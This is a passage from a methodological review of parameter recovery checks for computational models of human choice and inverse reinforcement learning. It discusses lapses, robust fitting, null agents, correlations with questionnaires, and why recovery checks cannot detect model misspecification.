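In the discounting task, choosing at random on 5% of trials affects three choices, and about half of those will match what the person would have chosen anyway. This is still enough to halve the correlation between true and recovered β, but it doesn't affect recovery of the discount rate.

The estimate of a consistent person's β depends almost entirely on their rare mistakes. Suppose two foods differ in value by 1. A person with a β of 3 takes the better one 95.3% of the time. If 5% of their choices are coin flips, this falls to 93.0%, and the estimate of β tends toward 2.6. A person with a β of 6 gets an estimate of about 3.6. Even a person who otherwise never makes a mistake would get only 3.7, because the coin flips alone produce the worse food 2.5% of the time. Estimates for highly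 consistent people therefore fall in a narrow range, even when their true β values differ widely, and more trials won't fix this.

One remedy is to estimate the share of random choices as an additional parameter, the lapse rate. In the learning task, the estimated rate was 5.3%, close to the true rate of 5%. In the discounting task, it averaged 7.7% when no choices were random, and the correlation for β on clean data dropped from 0.77 to 0.42. With only 60 choices, it is hard to distinguish a person who lapses from one with a low β.

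Guo and colleagues recommend changing the fitting criterion instead, using loss functions from computer vision. The robust fits in the table replace the logarithm of each choice's probability with a similar function that can't fall below a fixed limit. A choice with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss under the ordinary logarithm but 3.7 under the replacement, so a single unlikely choice has less influence on the fit.

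The replacement can bias estimates in a way that correlations don't measure. For a softmax model with plenty of clean data, it is highest when every log-odds is 1.25 times its true value, so β comes out 25% too high. Dividing the estimates by 1.25 would remove this bias if no choices were random, but the right correction for contaminated data depends on how many choices are random. The results also depend on the strength of the robust fit, which the researcher has to choose in advance. The most extreme version that Guo and colleagues tried, which minimizes the absolute error of each prediction, had a correlation near zero for β even on clean data.

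### Power to detect a group difference

Danwitz and colleagues suggest using the recovery correlation r as an indicator of statistical power. If the errors are independent of the true values, a difference between groups, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by r, and the number of participants needed to detect it is multiplied by 1/r². For their exploration bonus, r was 0.82 with 100 trials and 0.94 with 500. A study with 100 trials would need 31% more participants than one with 500 to have the same power, which is often cheaper than keeping each person five times as long.

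Full simulation is safer because it doesn't assume independent errors. The researcher sets a true difference between two groups, simulates choices for both, fits them exactly as she plans to fit the real ones, and runs the planned test. She repeats this many times, and the share of repetitions with a significant result is the power. Repeating the procedure with no true difference gives the false positive rate, which would have revealed the problem with the t-test on hierarchical estimates.

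Guo and colleagues ran such an analysis for the learning rate, with a significance threshold of p < 0.001. Maximum likelihood detected a difference of 0.8 standard deviations 93% of the time on clean data, but only 9% of the time when 5% of choices were random. The recovery correlation fell only from 0.69 to 0.49, which by the formula above should have left the power at a little over 50%. The random choices must therefore have distorted the estimates in some way besides adding scatter.

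The robust fit from the table kept 59% power. The absolute-error version had the highest power, 71%, although it recovered the learning rate with a lower correlation than maximum likelihood did and could hardly recover β. A researcher who chose an estimator by its recovery correlations would have rejected the one most likely to detect this difference.

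## Recovery checks on reward models fitted to people and animals

A patient with apathy may care too little about rewards or may find effort too unpleasant, and a doctor would like to know which. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether estimates from reward models are accurate and stable enough to follow patients over time. They fitted the models to 67 healthy volunteers, all tested twice, four weeks apart, and most on two tasks. In their recovery check, some parameters were recovered almost exactly and one wasn't recovered at all. The model's equations explain most of this difference between parameters.

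### A scaling factor that came back at 0.04

The volunteers judged rewards such as a chocolate cookie, punishments such as a scratched phone screen, and efforts such as climbing five flights of stairs. They rated each item, chose between pairs of items of the same kind, and accepted or refused trade-offs, for instance climbing the stairs to get the cookie. The model gives each item one hidden value V and uses it for all three kinds of answer:

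rating of A = S(β_rating × V(A))

P(left) = S(β_pair × (V(left) − V(right)))

P(accept) = S(β_trade × (V(benefit) − V(cost)))

S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve. In the last line, the size of a cost is a positive number. The three β's are scaling factors, and in the two choice tasks they serve as the rationality parameter.

Jaffré and colleagues summarized the volunteers' parameter estimates as distributions and drew 1,000 simulated people from them. They generated ratings and choices for each simulated person, with as much noise as in the real data, and refitted the whole model to the simulated data.

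| Quantity | Correlation between generating and recovered values |
|---|---|
| Average value of rewards, punishments, efforts | 0.91, 0.88, 0.89 |
| Spread of values among rewards, punishments, efforts | 0.42, 0.43, 0.46 |
| β_rating | 0.91 |
| β_trade | 0.57 |
| β_pair | 0.04 |

The simulated people chose the better reward in a pair far too reliably for anyone to estimate β_pair. Their β_pair averaged about 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and two rewards picked at random differ by about 3 points on average. When two rewards are 3 points apart, a person with a β_pair of 4 chooses the worse one about 6 times in a million, and a person with a β_pair of 6.5 does so about 3 times in a billion. Each simulated person made 144 pairwise choices, so nearly all the evidence about β_pair came from the few pairs whose rewards were almost equal.

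β_trade did better because many of the simulated people had low values of it. About a quarter were below 1, where a person makes the wrong decision about 5% of the time even when benefit and cost differ by 3 points. Ratings are more informative still, since they are graded answers and each one depends on the size of β_rating × V. The 0.91 for β_rating also owes something to how much the simulated people differed. The standard deviation of β_rating was as large as its average, about 1.6, while the average value of rewards varied by only a quarter of its size.

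The spread of values among items is also hard to estimate when a person makes few mistakes, because someone who nearly always picks the better item shows only the order of the items, not how far apart they are. Choices between rewards contain no information about the average value, because adding 2 points to every reward changes none of those choices.

Jaffré and colleagues repeated the check without noise and still recovered the spreads at only a little over 0.5. They concluded that the model has too many parameters for these data. That may be right, but the noise-free check isn't a clean test of it. They removed the noise by making everyone pick the better option every time, which also removes the information that occasional mistakes give about the size of a difference.

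As with β and the reward weights in general, the behavior doesn't determine the overall scale. Here the prior sets it by centering each reward on +5 and each punishment and effort on −5. The simulated people matched this prior well, with average values of 4.9, −6.4 and −4.2, so the correlations of about 0.9 hold for people whose values are roughly as large as the prior assumes. A patient who had lost interest only in rewards would stand out, because all three kinds of item share the same scaling factors. But if a patient cared half as much about everything, the fit would tend to produce ordinary values and smaller scaling factors, the ambiguity that van Maanen and Miletić describe.

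### Fatigue and the cost of effort

In the second task, 58 of the volunteers squeezed a handgrip 60 times for fictitious sums between 1 cent and €20, and a harder squeeze earned a larger share of the sum. The model has a weight on the money, Ki, and a cost of effort that grows during the session:

cost = Kc × (1 + Kf × t/60) × u²

Here u is the effort and t is the trial number. Kc measures how much a person dislikes effort at the start, and Kf measures how much this dislike increases with fatigue. The correlations were about 0.9 for Ki and Kc and 0.5 for Kf when the fit used each simulated person's true maximum strength.

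A higher Kc can offset a lower Kf. The volunteers' averages on the first visit were 0.042 for Kc and 0.74 for Kf, so the weight on effort rises from 0.042 to 0.073 over the session. With a Kc of 0.048 and a Kf of 0.40, it rises from 0.048 to 0.067. The average weight is the same in both cases, so only the trend across 60 noisy squeezes distinguishes them. Kf was recovered at 0.97 without noise, so the failure is one of practical rather than structural identifiability.

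The same trade-off can produce false differences between groups. Jaffré and colleagues simulated populations that differed in chosen parameters, compared samples of 35 to 300 people, and counted how often a t-test found a difference in a parameter they hadn't changed. The rate was mostly 5% to 10% but reached 34% for the largest differences and samples, mainly because the fit attributed part of a true change in Kc or Kf to the other parameter. In the rating and choice tasks, the rate stayed below 15%. Larger samples make this problem worse because they make a small systematic error easier to detect.

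They also used simulation to compare two ways of setting the hardest squeeze a person is capable of, which the model requires but nobody observes. Researchers usually take the strongest squeeze in the session, but an apathetic patient may never come close to their limit. The alternative is to estimate the maximum along with the other parameters. This gave clearly better results when the assumed maximum exceeded the true one by more than about 20%, and made little difference below that. For an apathetic patient, the usual method sets the maximum too low, so estimating it may not help much in the case that prompted the comparison.

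### Simulated people unlike the real ones

Lockwood, Wittmann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort*, found much higher correlations in a similar task. Their 38 participants could rest for 1 credit or squeeze a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for 2 to 10 credits. On half of the 200 trials, the credits went to a stranger. The model that described most participants best values an offer of R credits for effort E at

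V = R − K × E²

with one K for work that benefits oneself, another for work that benefits the stranger, and a single β. The correlations between generating and recovered values were 0.98 for both K's and 0.80 for β.

Lockwood and colleagues took the generating values from a grid rather than from participants. The grid had 16 values of each K, from 0 to 1.5, and 101 values of β, from 0 to 10. They simulated one agent for each of the 25,856 combinations, after adding a little random variation. The participants' median K was 0.07 for themselves and 0.15 for the stranger, both near the bottom of the grid's range.

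The K's on this wide grid have a standard deviation of about 0.46. By the earlier formula, a recovery correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09, slightly more than the difference between the two medians. The errors are probably smaller at the participants' low values, because an agent with a high K refuses almost every offer, so its choices reveal little about how high its K is. The correlation can't confirm this, but a second simulation from the participants' own estimates would show how well the task ranks people within their actual range.

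The good result also depends on leaving out a free weight on reward. Lockwood and colleagues tried versions with such a weight and found them generally not identifiable. If the weight multiplies R, it can be distinguished from β only through the fixed value of resting, 1 credit. Without the weight, the chosen model values a credit for the stranger the same as a credit for oneself and attributes the whole difference between the two kinds of trial to K.

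Invented generating values can also distort comparisons between models. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people value payoffs to others and how they learn what others value. In each round, one player chose between two allocations, each giving 1 to 5 points to the chooser and 1 to 5 to another player. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for the chooser's values. The best one had seven parameters: weights on the chooser's payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead, plus three exponents that let value grow faster or slower than the payoffs.

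They then took the best formula of each size, from one parameter to nine, and simulated 73 choosers playing 60 rounds each. They drew every parameter uniformly from the range the fit allows. The average correlation fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.90 with three, 0.67 with four and 0.44 with nine.

However, the decline isn't steady. The average was 0.45 with six parameters but 0.63 with seven. The two formulas differ only in that the six-parameter one fixes the weight on one's own payoff at 1, while the seven-parameter one estimates it. Recovery was probably better with seven parameters because the two sets of simulated choosers were different. With the weight fixed at 1, a chooser's own payoff dominates most decisions, and the other parameters have little effect. In the seven-parameter simulation, the weight was anywhere between −1 and 1, so many choosers gave their own payoff little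 weight, and the effects of the other parameters were easier to detect.

Half of those choosers preferred to earn less, compared with 11% of the real participants, whose average weight was 0.68. The real participants are therefore more like the six-parameter simulation in this respect, and 0.63 may be too optimistic for them.

Tests of new IRL methods in machine learning normally use invented rewards too. Cao and colleagues' example with 10 states and 5 actions is typical, and the work on behavioral motifs in mice also began with simulated environments whose rewards were known. Invented rewards let researchers repeat each other's tests, compare methods on the same problem, and include difficult cases that no dataset contains. But the rewards are often simple and the demonstrations plentiful, so a method that succeeds in these tests may still fail on a particular participant's 200 choices.

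Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, had people infer reward weights from behavior, as the algorithm does. In a game that 510 people played online, each player steered a robot around a grid to collect coins while avoiding a computer-controlled predator. The predator had a reward weight of 1 for one of three features (trees, red ground or the player's robot) and 0 for the other two. In the first experiment, 150 players watched the predator move and rated its preference for each feature. Of these players, 99.3% did better than they would have without learning anything.

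The true reward was known here because the experimenters had programmed it. But players only had to identify which of three features mattered, and the predator in this experiment always took its best available action. Recovering graded weights from an inconsistent chooser is much harder. The study used IRL to model how players reached their conclusions. In the best model, players tried out possible weights and kept those that explained the predator's moves, but this model accounted for only about 9% of the variance in their ratings.

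The model represents the players' own values with a parameter called threat sensitivity, which sets how bad it is to get caught. Wise and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 simulated games and used it to estimate both threat sensitivity and how unpredictable each player assumed the predator to be. Players with higher threat sensitivity spent less time near the richest coins, while assumed unpredictability made no clear difference. In their discussion, Wise and colleagues attribute the effect to assumed unpredictability instead, which contradicts these estimates. The threat sensitivity estimates and the time near the coins come from the same moves, so their association suggests that the model describes the behavior sensibly, but it isn't independent evidence that the parameter measures fear of getting caught.

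### Good averages from poor individual estimates

After checking recovery on invented choosers, Stanley and colleagues ran a parametric bootstrap from the 73 participants' estimates. For each of the seven parameters, they compared the average recovered value with the average of the original estimates. Averaging over 73 people cancels most of the noise but does not remove bias.

For the exponent on the other player's payoff, the correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.67 in the first simulation, but the average recovered value in the second had almost no bias. Participants' estimates averaged 1.34, more than four standard errors above 1. The data therefore support the conclusion that, on average, concern for another's payoff grows faster than the payoff itself, but the estimate for any single participant is rough.

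For the other two exponents, the individual estimates were worse and the averages were biased. Stanley and colleagues express each bias as a share of the standard deviation between participants:

| Exponent on | Recovery correlation | Average estimate | Bias | Average after subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.39 | 0.83 | +0.31 | about 0.60 |
| Other's payoff | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
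| Inequality | 0.37 | 1.38 | −0.37 | about 1.64 |

Both biases push the average toward 1, so Stanley and colleagues conclude that the true effects are stronger than their estimates. The bounds of the fit probably cause much of the bias. Exponents had to lie between 0.02 and 2, and values spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of 0.57. The participants' estimates had standard deviations of about 0.7, which is only possible if many of them were near the bounds. The bounds then push the refitted estimates inward, as in the earlier example of a capped β. Some participants' true exponents may not have been at the bounds, so the corrected averages in the table are rough.

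Other summaries of a group can be inaccurate even when the average is unbiased. A third of the participants had a negative estimated weight on the other player's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite, and they conclude that such motives are more common than earlier work suggested. But the average weight was only 0.05, so many people must have a true weight close to zero, and estimation error will give some of them an estimate with the wrong sign. The error also widens the distribution of estimates, which inflates the number of people who seem strongly spiteful or strongly generous. One could test the claim about spite by simulating a population in which nobody has a negative weight and counting the negative estimates.

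Both of these checks concern fits to participants' own choices. The participants also predicted other players' choices, and a second fit used those predictions to estimate their initial beliefs about others. To check this second fit, Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairs of players for 24 rounds each and recovered the initial belief about the other player's generosity with a correlation of 0.89. The simulated players weighed only their own payoff and the other player's. Estimating beliefs in the seven-parameter model is harder, because the predictions must contain enough information to estimate what someone believes about all seven of another person's parameters.

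### Refitting one stage

To build their pedestrian model, Kim and colleagues first train a reward function together with four policies. Each policy maximizes that reward but adds it up explicitly over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10). They then freeze the reward function and policies and fit a small neural network, called a router, which gives each of the four planning depths a probability in each situation. A participant's predicted behavior is a mixture of the four policies, weighted by these probabilities.

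Kim and colleagues computed two measures for each person from the router. The depth shift is the average planning depth near vehicles minus the average depth away from them. Depth variability measures how much the choice of depth depends on the situation in general. They also computed both measures for a second task, in which 47 people drove along a simulated highway, with planning depths between 12 and 24 steps.

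Kim and colleagues checked recovery by simulating agents, each of which used one participant's fitted router and the four trained policies. Each agent faced the same maps or traffic scenarios as the participant, in the same order, so there was about as much simulated data as real data. They then fitted a new router to the simulated behavior. On the pedestrian task, the rank correlation between generating and recovered values was 0.90 for the depth shift and 0.59 for depth variability. On the highway task, they trained the entire model three times. The correlation for the depth shift was 0.72, 0.81 and 0.84 in the separate runs, and 0.77 after averaging each person's measure over the runs.

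The reward function played no part in these results. The agents acted with the trained policies, and the refit received those same policies, so it only had to estimate how the agents had mixed them. When Kim and colleagues fit real data, they must also learn the reward and the policies. A wrong reward would produce wrong policies, and the router would then choose among policies that don't match how the person plans. The check can't detect this error because it simulates and fits with the same policies.

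Repeated training gives an idea of how much error the recovery check leaves out. On the highway task, participants' depth shifts from different training runs had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, although the runs used the same data. On the pedestrian task, the correlation was 0.53, and both figures are well below the recovery correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. So even if the router recovers the depth shift well once the policies are fixed, the result depends heavily on which policies the training produced.

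The learned rewards were more consistent, with correlations between runs of about 0.80 on the pedestrian task and 0.87 on the highway task. These correlations show that training is fairly repeatable, but not that the reward is correct, since several runs can converge on the same wrong reward.

A check of the full pipeline would start from a known reward, train policies on it, simulate behavior, and then repeat every stage from scratch. Kim and colleagues name this as a further step because it could distinguish a real depth shift from choices that only become noisier near a vehicle. It would take a lot of computing, since each training round already needs about four times as much processor time as standard IRL, but testing even ten or so simulated people would be better than testing none. The researcher would also have to compare the known and recovered rewards in a way that allows for equivalent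 rewards, as Skalse and Abate do.

Refitting one stage is still worth doing first because it takes little compute and a failure is informative. Recovery of depth variability was only 0.59 even when the fit used exactly the right policies, so the full pipeline is unlikely to recover it better.

### Agents with nothing to find

A recovery correlation does not measure bias, so Kim and colleagues also built null agents, which lack the property the measure is supposed to detect. Each null agent used the four planning depths in one participant's overall proportions in every situation, so its true depth shift and depth variability were both zero.

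The refitted null agents had a median depth variability of 0.25 rather than zero on the pedestrian task, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary agents. On the highway task, the medians were 0.16 and 0.49, respectively. More than half of a typical pedestrian's depth variability could therefore be an artifact of the fit.

This happens because depth variability can't be negative. Fitting a router to limited data always produces some chance differences between situations, and these increase the estimate whichever way they go. Variances, absolute values and other measures that can't be negative have the same problem. In the earlier example with 300 food choices, each weight had a standard error of about 0.13. If a person's true weight on health is zero, the estimates will average zero, but their absolute values will average about 0.10. A researcher who uses absolute values to measure how strongly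 people respond to health would therefore report a response even in people who have none.

Training length also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained the pedestrian router for 10,000 steps instead of 250, average depth variability rose from 0.31 to 1.13 and predictions for new episodes got worse. The longer fit had evidently overfit the training data. They chose 500 steps, using a rule that combined predictive accuracy with agreement between training runs.

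The depth shift can be positive or negative, so its errors partly cancel across people. Null agents still had a median absolute shift of 0.18 steps on the pedestrian task, compared with 0.73 for ordinary agents. On the highway task, where each value came from only eight episodes, the figures were 0.43 and 0.97. A half-step shift in one person on the highway task is therefore weak evidence of a real shift.

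Null agents are easy to add to most recovery checks. The researcher takes the fitted model, sets the quantity of interest to zero, leaves everything else unchanged, and refits. The results give a baseline for the real estimates. Each participant should ideally have a separate null agent, because the baseline may differ between people, and those differences can create false correlations.

### Correlations with questionnaires

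Researchers often correlate fitted parameters with questionnaires to find out whether a parameter reflects something about a person outside the laboratory. Recovery limits how large such a correlation can be. If the estimation errors are unrelated to everything else, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × r × √q

where r is the recovery correlation and q is the reliability of the questionnaire. In Jaffré and colleagues' study, the correlation between visits for the questionnaires averaged about 0.60. With this as q and a recovery correlation of 0.45, as for the spread of values, even a perfect relationship would produce an average observed correlation of only 0.35.

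When a parameter is recovered poorly, failing to find a correlation with it may mean very little. With 58 participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of about 0.36, before any correction for testing several questionnaires. The fatigue parameter Kf had a recovery correlation of 0.5, so its true correlation with a questionnaire would have to be at least 0.72 to produce an observed correlation that large. Jaffré and colleagues found no correlation between Kf and any questionnaire after correcting for multiple tests, but their study could easily have missed a weaker one.

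The simulated limit is also optimistic because it assumes that people follow the model and don't change. The two visits allow a comparison with real behavior. If both assumptions held, the correlation between visits would be about r²:

| Parameter | r in simulation | r² | Correlation between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of rewards | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Average value of punishments | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
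| Average value of efforts | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Weight on money (Ki) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Cost of effort (Kc) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Fatigue (Kf) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Poor recovery is enough to explain the low correlation between visits for fatigue, but not for the cost of effort. Either people's dislike of effort changed over four weeks, or their behavior varies in ways the model doesn't describe. Jaffré and colleagues lean partly toward the second explanation, since simple summaries of the same behavior were about as stable as the fitted parameters, and sometimes slightly more so.

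The correlations they did find involve a well-recovered quantity. People who reported more fatigue or distress gave efforts more negative values, with a correlation of −0.47 in both cases. Dividing by 0.89 to allow for recovery changes this only to −0.53. But the ratings and the questionnaires are both self-reports, so part of the agreement may come from how people describe themselves. The value of effort in the rating and choice tasks correlated at only −0.18 with the cost of effort in the handgrip task. Both measures recover well, so estimation error can't explain the weak correlation, and the two probably measure different things.

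The formula fails when the errors are related to the questionnaire. In Kim and colleagues' pedestrian data, more anxious people had lower depth variability, with a correlation of −0.295. Dividing by the recovery correlation of 0.59 gives −0.50, which would be a strong relationship. However, they also correlated each simulated agent's recovered depth variability with the anxiety score of the participant it came from. The correlation was −0.17 for the ordinary agents and −0.24 for the null agents, whose planning depth doesn't depend on the situation.

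So the correlation with anxiety doesn't require any difference in how people adjust their planning. The router can find more false differences between situations when a person uses several depths than when they nearly always plan to the same depth. If anxious people use a narrower mix of depths, their estimated depth variability will be lower. Kim and colleagues accept that the correlation could arise this way. The mix itself was recovered with a rank correlation of 0.83, so it would be a safer measure to relate to anxiety.

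The highway result passes this test. More impulsive drivers had larger depth shifts, with a correlation of 0.29, or 0.42 after adjusting for their task scores. With the same adjustment, the correlations were between −0.19 and 0.11 for null agents, compared with 0.28 for ordinary agents.

Even so, the correlation is surprisingly large for such an unreliable measure. Averaging three training runs that agree at only 0.20 gives a reliability of about 0.43 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and its square root is 0.65. If we also allow for the recovery correlation of 0.77, an observed correlation of 0.29 implies a true one of about 0.6, and 0.42 implies more than 0.8. Kim and colleagues point out that parameters from laboratory tasks often correlate only weakly with questionnaires. With only 47 drivers, chance probably inflated the observed correlation.

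## Why a passed check cannot show that the model is right

Kim and colleagues' recovery check could not detect a wrong reward function, because they simulated and refitted with the same policies. No recovery check can detect an error in anything that stays the same between simulation and refit, and the choice rule and the reward formula always stay the same. Adding participants or getting a higher recovery correlation does not remove this limitation.

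### The argument

Suppose a participant's choices are D, and the researcher's estimator turns them into fitted values θ. She simulates new choices from the model at θ, on the same task, and refits the model to them. The argument has four steps:

1. The model, the task, the estimator and θ together determine the distribution of the recovered values. The real choices D affect it only through θ.
2. Take two people who do the same task and whose choices give the same θ, although one of them chooses as the model describes and the other does not.
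3. By step 1, the recovered values have the same distribution for both people.
4. Bias, correlation, coverage and every other score that compares generating with recovered values therefore has the same distribution too, and the check is equally likely to pass for both.

For example, two people choose 200 times between a chocolate bar and an apple, and each takes the bar 160 times. One takes it with a probability of 80% on every trial. The other takes it 160 times in a row, then gets sick of chocolate and takes the apple the remaining 40 times. If the bar is worth 1 more than the apple, the estimate of β is log(160/40), or 1.39, for both. The check simulates choices from that estimate, so it runs the same simulation for both people.

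The order of the choices would easily distinguish these people. But in this model the number of bars contains all the information about β, so the order, which the check discards, is useful only for judging whether the model is right.

Researchers sometimes simulate with a recorded task sequence, as Woo and colleagues did with their reversal points. A schedule set in advance contains no information about how the participant chooses. If each pair of options depends on earlier answers, the sequence does reflect the participant's real choices, and the argument then applies to two people with the same fitted values and the same sequence. When the generating values come from a grid or a prior, the check may not use real choices at all. Ben-Artzi and colleagues, for example, finished their check before they analyzed any participant's data.

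A wrong model can also fail the check. The values fitted to a person who doesn't follow the model may lie in a range where recovery is poor, but the same can happen with a person who does follow it.

### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose someone is indifferent between the bar and the apple but has a habit of choosing whatever is on the left, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing the left item. The experimenter always puts the bar on the left, so the person takes it 82% of the time. A model without a habit term can fit this only as a preference. With β fixed at 1, it assigns the bar a value 1.5 higher than the apple's.

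The researcher then simulates 200 choices by someone who prefers the bar by 1.5. The refitted estimates average very close to 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.18. The check passes by any reasonable standard, yet the actual participant has no preference. Simulating 20,000 choices would reduce the standard error to 0.018, but the estimate of the participant's preference would still be off by 1.5.

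Randomizing the sides separates the habit from the preference. Suppose the bar is on the left in 100 trials and on the right in the other 100. A person with only the habit takes it 82% of the time when it is on the left and 18% when it is on the right, while a person with only the preference takes it 82% of the time on either side. In a model with both parameters, the preference is the average of the log-odds of taking the bar on each side, and the habit is half their difference. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, so the two people differ by about eight standard errors on both parameters.

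If the researcher had fitted this larger model to the original experiment, recovery would have failed. The bar was always on the left, so only the sum of preference and habit affected the choices. Removing the habit from the model makes the check pass without adding any information about the participant. A researcher who keeps simplifying her model until it recovers well can therefore end up with a wrong model whose parameters are easy to estimate.

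Randomization also doesn't correct the estimate if the model still leaves out the habit. Someone who prefers the bar by 1 and has the same habit takes it 92% of the time on the left and 38% on the right, or 65% overall. A model without the habit treats the difference between sides as noise and estimates the preference at 0.62 instead of 1. It would still pass a recovery check, because the check would simulate choices with a preference of 0.62 and recover that value.

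Real people have habits like this. In the first experiment by Ben-Artzi and colleagues, colored options appeared on the left or right at random. The 504 participants were told to ignore location and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They were still about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a reward than after no reward, even when neither of the previous colors was on offer. The researchers' model therefore includes a learned value for each location and a separate tendency to repeat or avoid the last location regardless of the outcome.

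### What a wrong model estimates

More choices would bring the estimate in the example above closer to 0.62, not to 1. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood estimates converge to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong. This limit, which econometricians call the pseudo-true value, may not be the right value of the parameter the researcher cares about.

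To define it, let g(y) be the real probability of a choice y, and f(y|θ) the probability under the model. The pseudo-true value is the θ that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL = E[log g(y)] − E[log f(y|θ)]

where both averages are over the real choices. As the econometrics notes *Model Selection* (2019) point out, the first term doesn't depend on the model. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing the average log-likelihood, which is what the estimator does when it has plenty of data.

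When the bar is always on the left, the divergence is zero at a preference of 1.5, so the model gets every choice probability right even though it is wrong about the reason for the choices. When the sides are random and the person has both a preference and a habit, the divergence can't fall below about 0.18 per choice, so the real data contain evidence against the model. A recovery check doesn't detect this evidence because it takes an estimate of the pseudo-true value, simulates data with that value as the truth, and measures how well the estimator recovers it.

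Even the error that the check reports may be wrong. White showed that standard significance tests are invalid for a misspecified model, and gave more robust ones. Suppose a person makes up their mind once every ten choices and repeats that decision until the next time. If they take the bar 82% of the time, their 200 choices carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the standard error is about 0.58. The check reports 0.18 because it simulates 200 independent choices.

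Even a badly wrong model can produce estimates that look ordinary. Shalizi notes in a review of White's later book on the subject that such estimates often follow a bell curve around the pseudo-true value.

### Planning errors that become rewards

Models of sequential choice need more assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences by assuming that people maximize expected rewards, given their beliefs about the consequences of their actions. The researcher usually has to decide in advance how far ahead a person plans, how steeply they discount the future and what they believe. If she gets one of these wrong, the estimated reward tends to shift to compensate for the error.

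Suppose that eating well brings a benefit ten steps later. A person gives this benefit a weight of 1 and has a discount factor of 0.8, so when they choose, it counts for 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies the weight by 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, and needs a weight of only 0.18 to match the choices. The person then seems to care little about health, when they care a lot but are impatient. If the person plans only five steps ahead, the benefit doesn't affect their choices, and the estimated weight is zero.

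Wrong beliefs can have the same effect. In the earlier road-crossing example, getting across safely was worth 10, getting hit was worth −5, and one attempt in five ended in a collision. Now suppose the pedestrian thinks collisions are only three quarters as likely as they really are. They expect stepping out to be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 5 = 7.75 on average, and they do it 47% of the time instead of 31%. A researcher who assumes the pedestrian knows the true risk will estimate the value of a collision at −1.25, because 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1.25 is also 7.75.

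Watching the pedestrian at other crossings may not reveal the model's mistake. If they underestimate every risk by a quarter, a collision value of −1.25 reproduces their choices at every crossing. The mistake would show if their beliefs changed. A sign showing the true risk would cut the rate of stepping out to 31%, while the fitted model predicts it would stay at 47%.

Larger mistakes are easier to spot. If the pedestrian thought collisions were a quarter as likely as they are, the estimated value of a collision would be +6.25, which would imply that they enjoyed getting hit. A value of −1.25 would seem plausible for a bold pedestrian.

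A softmax model with a separate reward for every state and action can fit any behavior perfectly, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that if the person doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own. So neither a test of such a model's fit in the environment where it was fitted nor a recovery check can reveal a wrong discount factor or belief.

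A reward formula with only a few parameters can't compensate for every error. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a standard IRL model that could explain their routes by a bonus for driving on ice. Even when the discount factor and two noise parameters were also fitted, the model drove more erratically than the original drivers and largely avoided one of two icy patches that those drivers had used about equally. These errors were visible only in comparison with the original routes.

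### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

Some of these errors are harmless, and Skalse and Abate work out which. Let g be the real process that turns a person's reward into behavior, and f the process the researcher assumes. If the true reward is R, the person's behavior is g(R), and with unlimited data the researcher ends up with a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

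- Every R′ that she could end up with is equivalent to R for the intended purpose.
- The assumed process f can produce any behavior that g can produce.
- Any two rewards that give the same behavior under f are equivalent for that purpose.
- The processes f and g are different.

The last condition is not met in a recovery check, because the researcher uses the same process to simulate the data and to fit it. Such a check can provide evidence about the third condition, but not about the first, which depends on how real people turn rewards into behavior. The simulation leaves that out.

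What counts as equivalent depends on the purpose. If the researcher only needs the best policy, the softmax model with the ordinary maximum can work even when the choices don't follow a softmax curve. It gives a reward with the right best policies whenever the real chooser takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. If she wants the reward to rank all policies correctly, the real chooser has to follow the assumed rule, although β can have any value. The same is true of the version with the smoothed maximum. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices works for essentially no other behavior.

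A left-side habit can meet the first condition or violate it. If a person with a habit of 1.5 prefers the left-hand food by 0.5, the model without a habit estimates the preference at 2, which is far too high but still favors the food they prefer. If they prefer the other food by 0.5, they still take the left-hand one 73% of the time, and the model misidentifies their favorite.

An incorrect β does little harm because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal. If a single reward close to the true one explains their behavior in every environment considered, a policy learned from them will perform about as well in a new environment as they would, apart from estimation error. This guarantee can be modest, since a robot that learned from the overconfident pedestrian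 would cross the road as riskily as the pedestrian does.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to them. However small the error, the estimated reward can be about half the maximum possible distance from the true one. This is again a worst case, and the estimate may be much closer with a simple formula. In the health example, if the person's discount factor were 0.94 and the researcher assumed 0.95, the estimated weight would be only 10% too low.

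Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model is robust to arbitrary small changes in behavior, but the proof relies on rewards close to zero. Someone who barely prefers the bar and someone who barely prefers the apple make nearly the same choices, even though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate suggest that setting a minimum size for the reward would be a natural way to exclude such cases.

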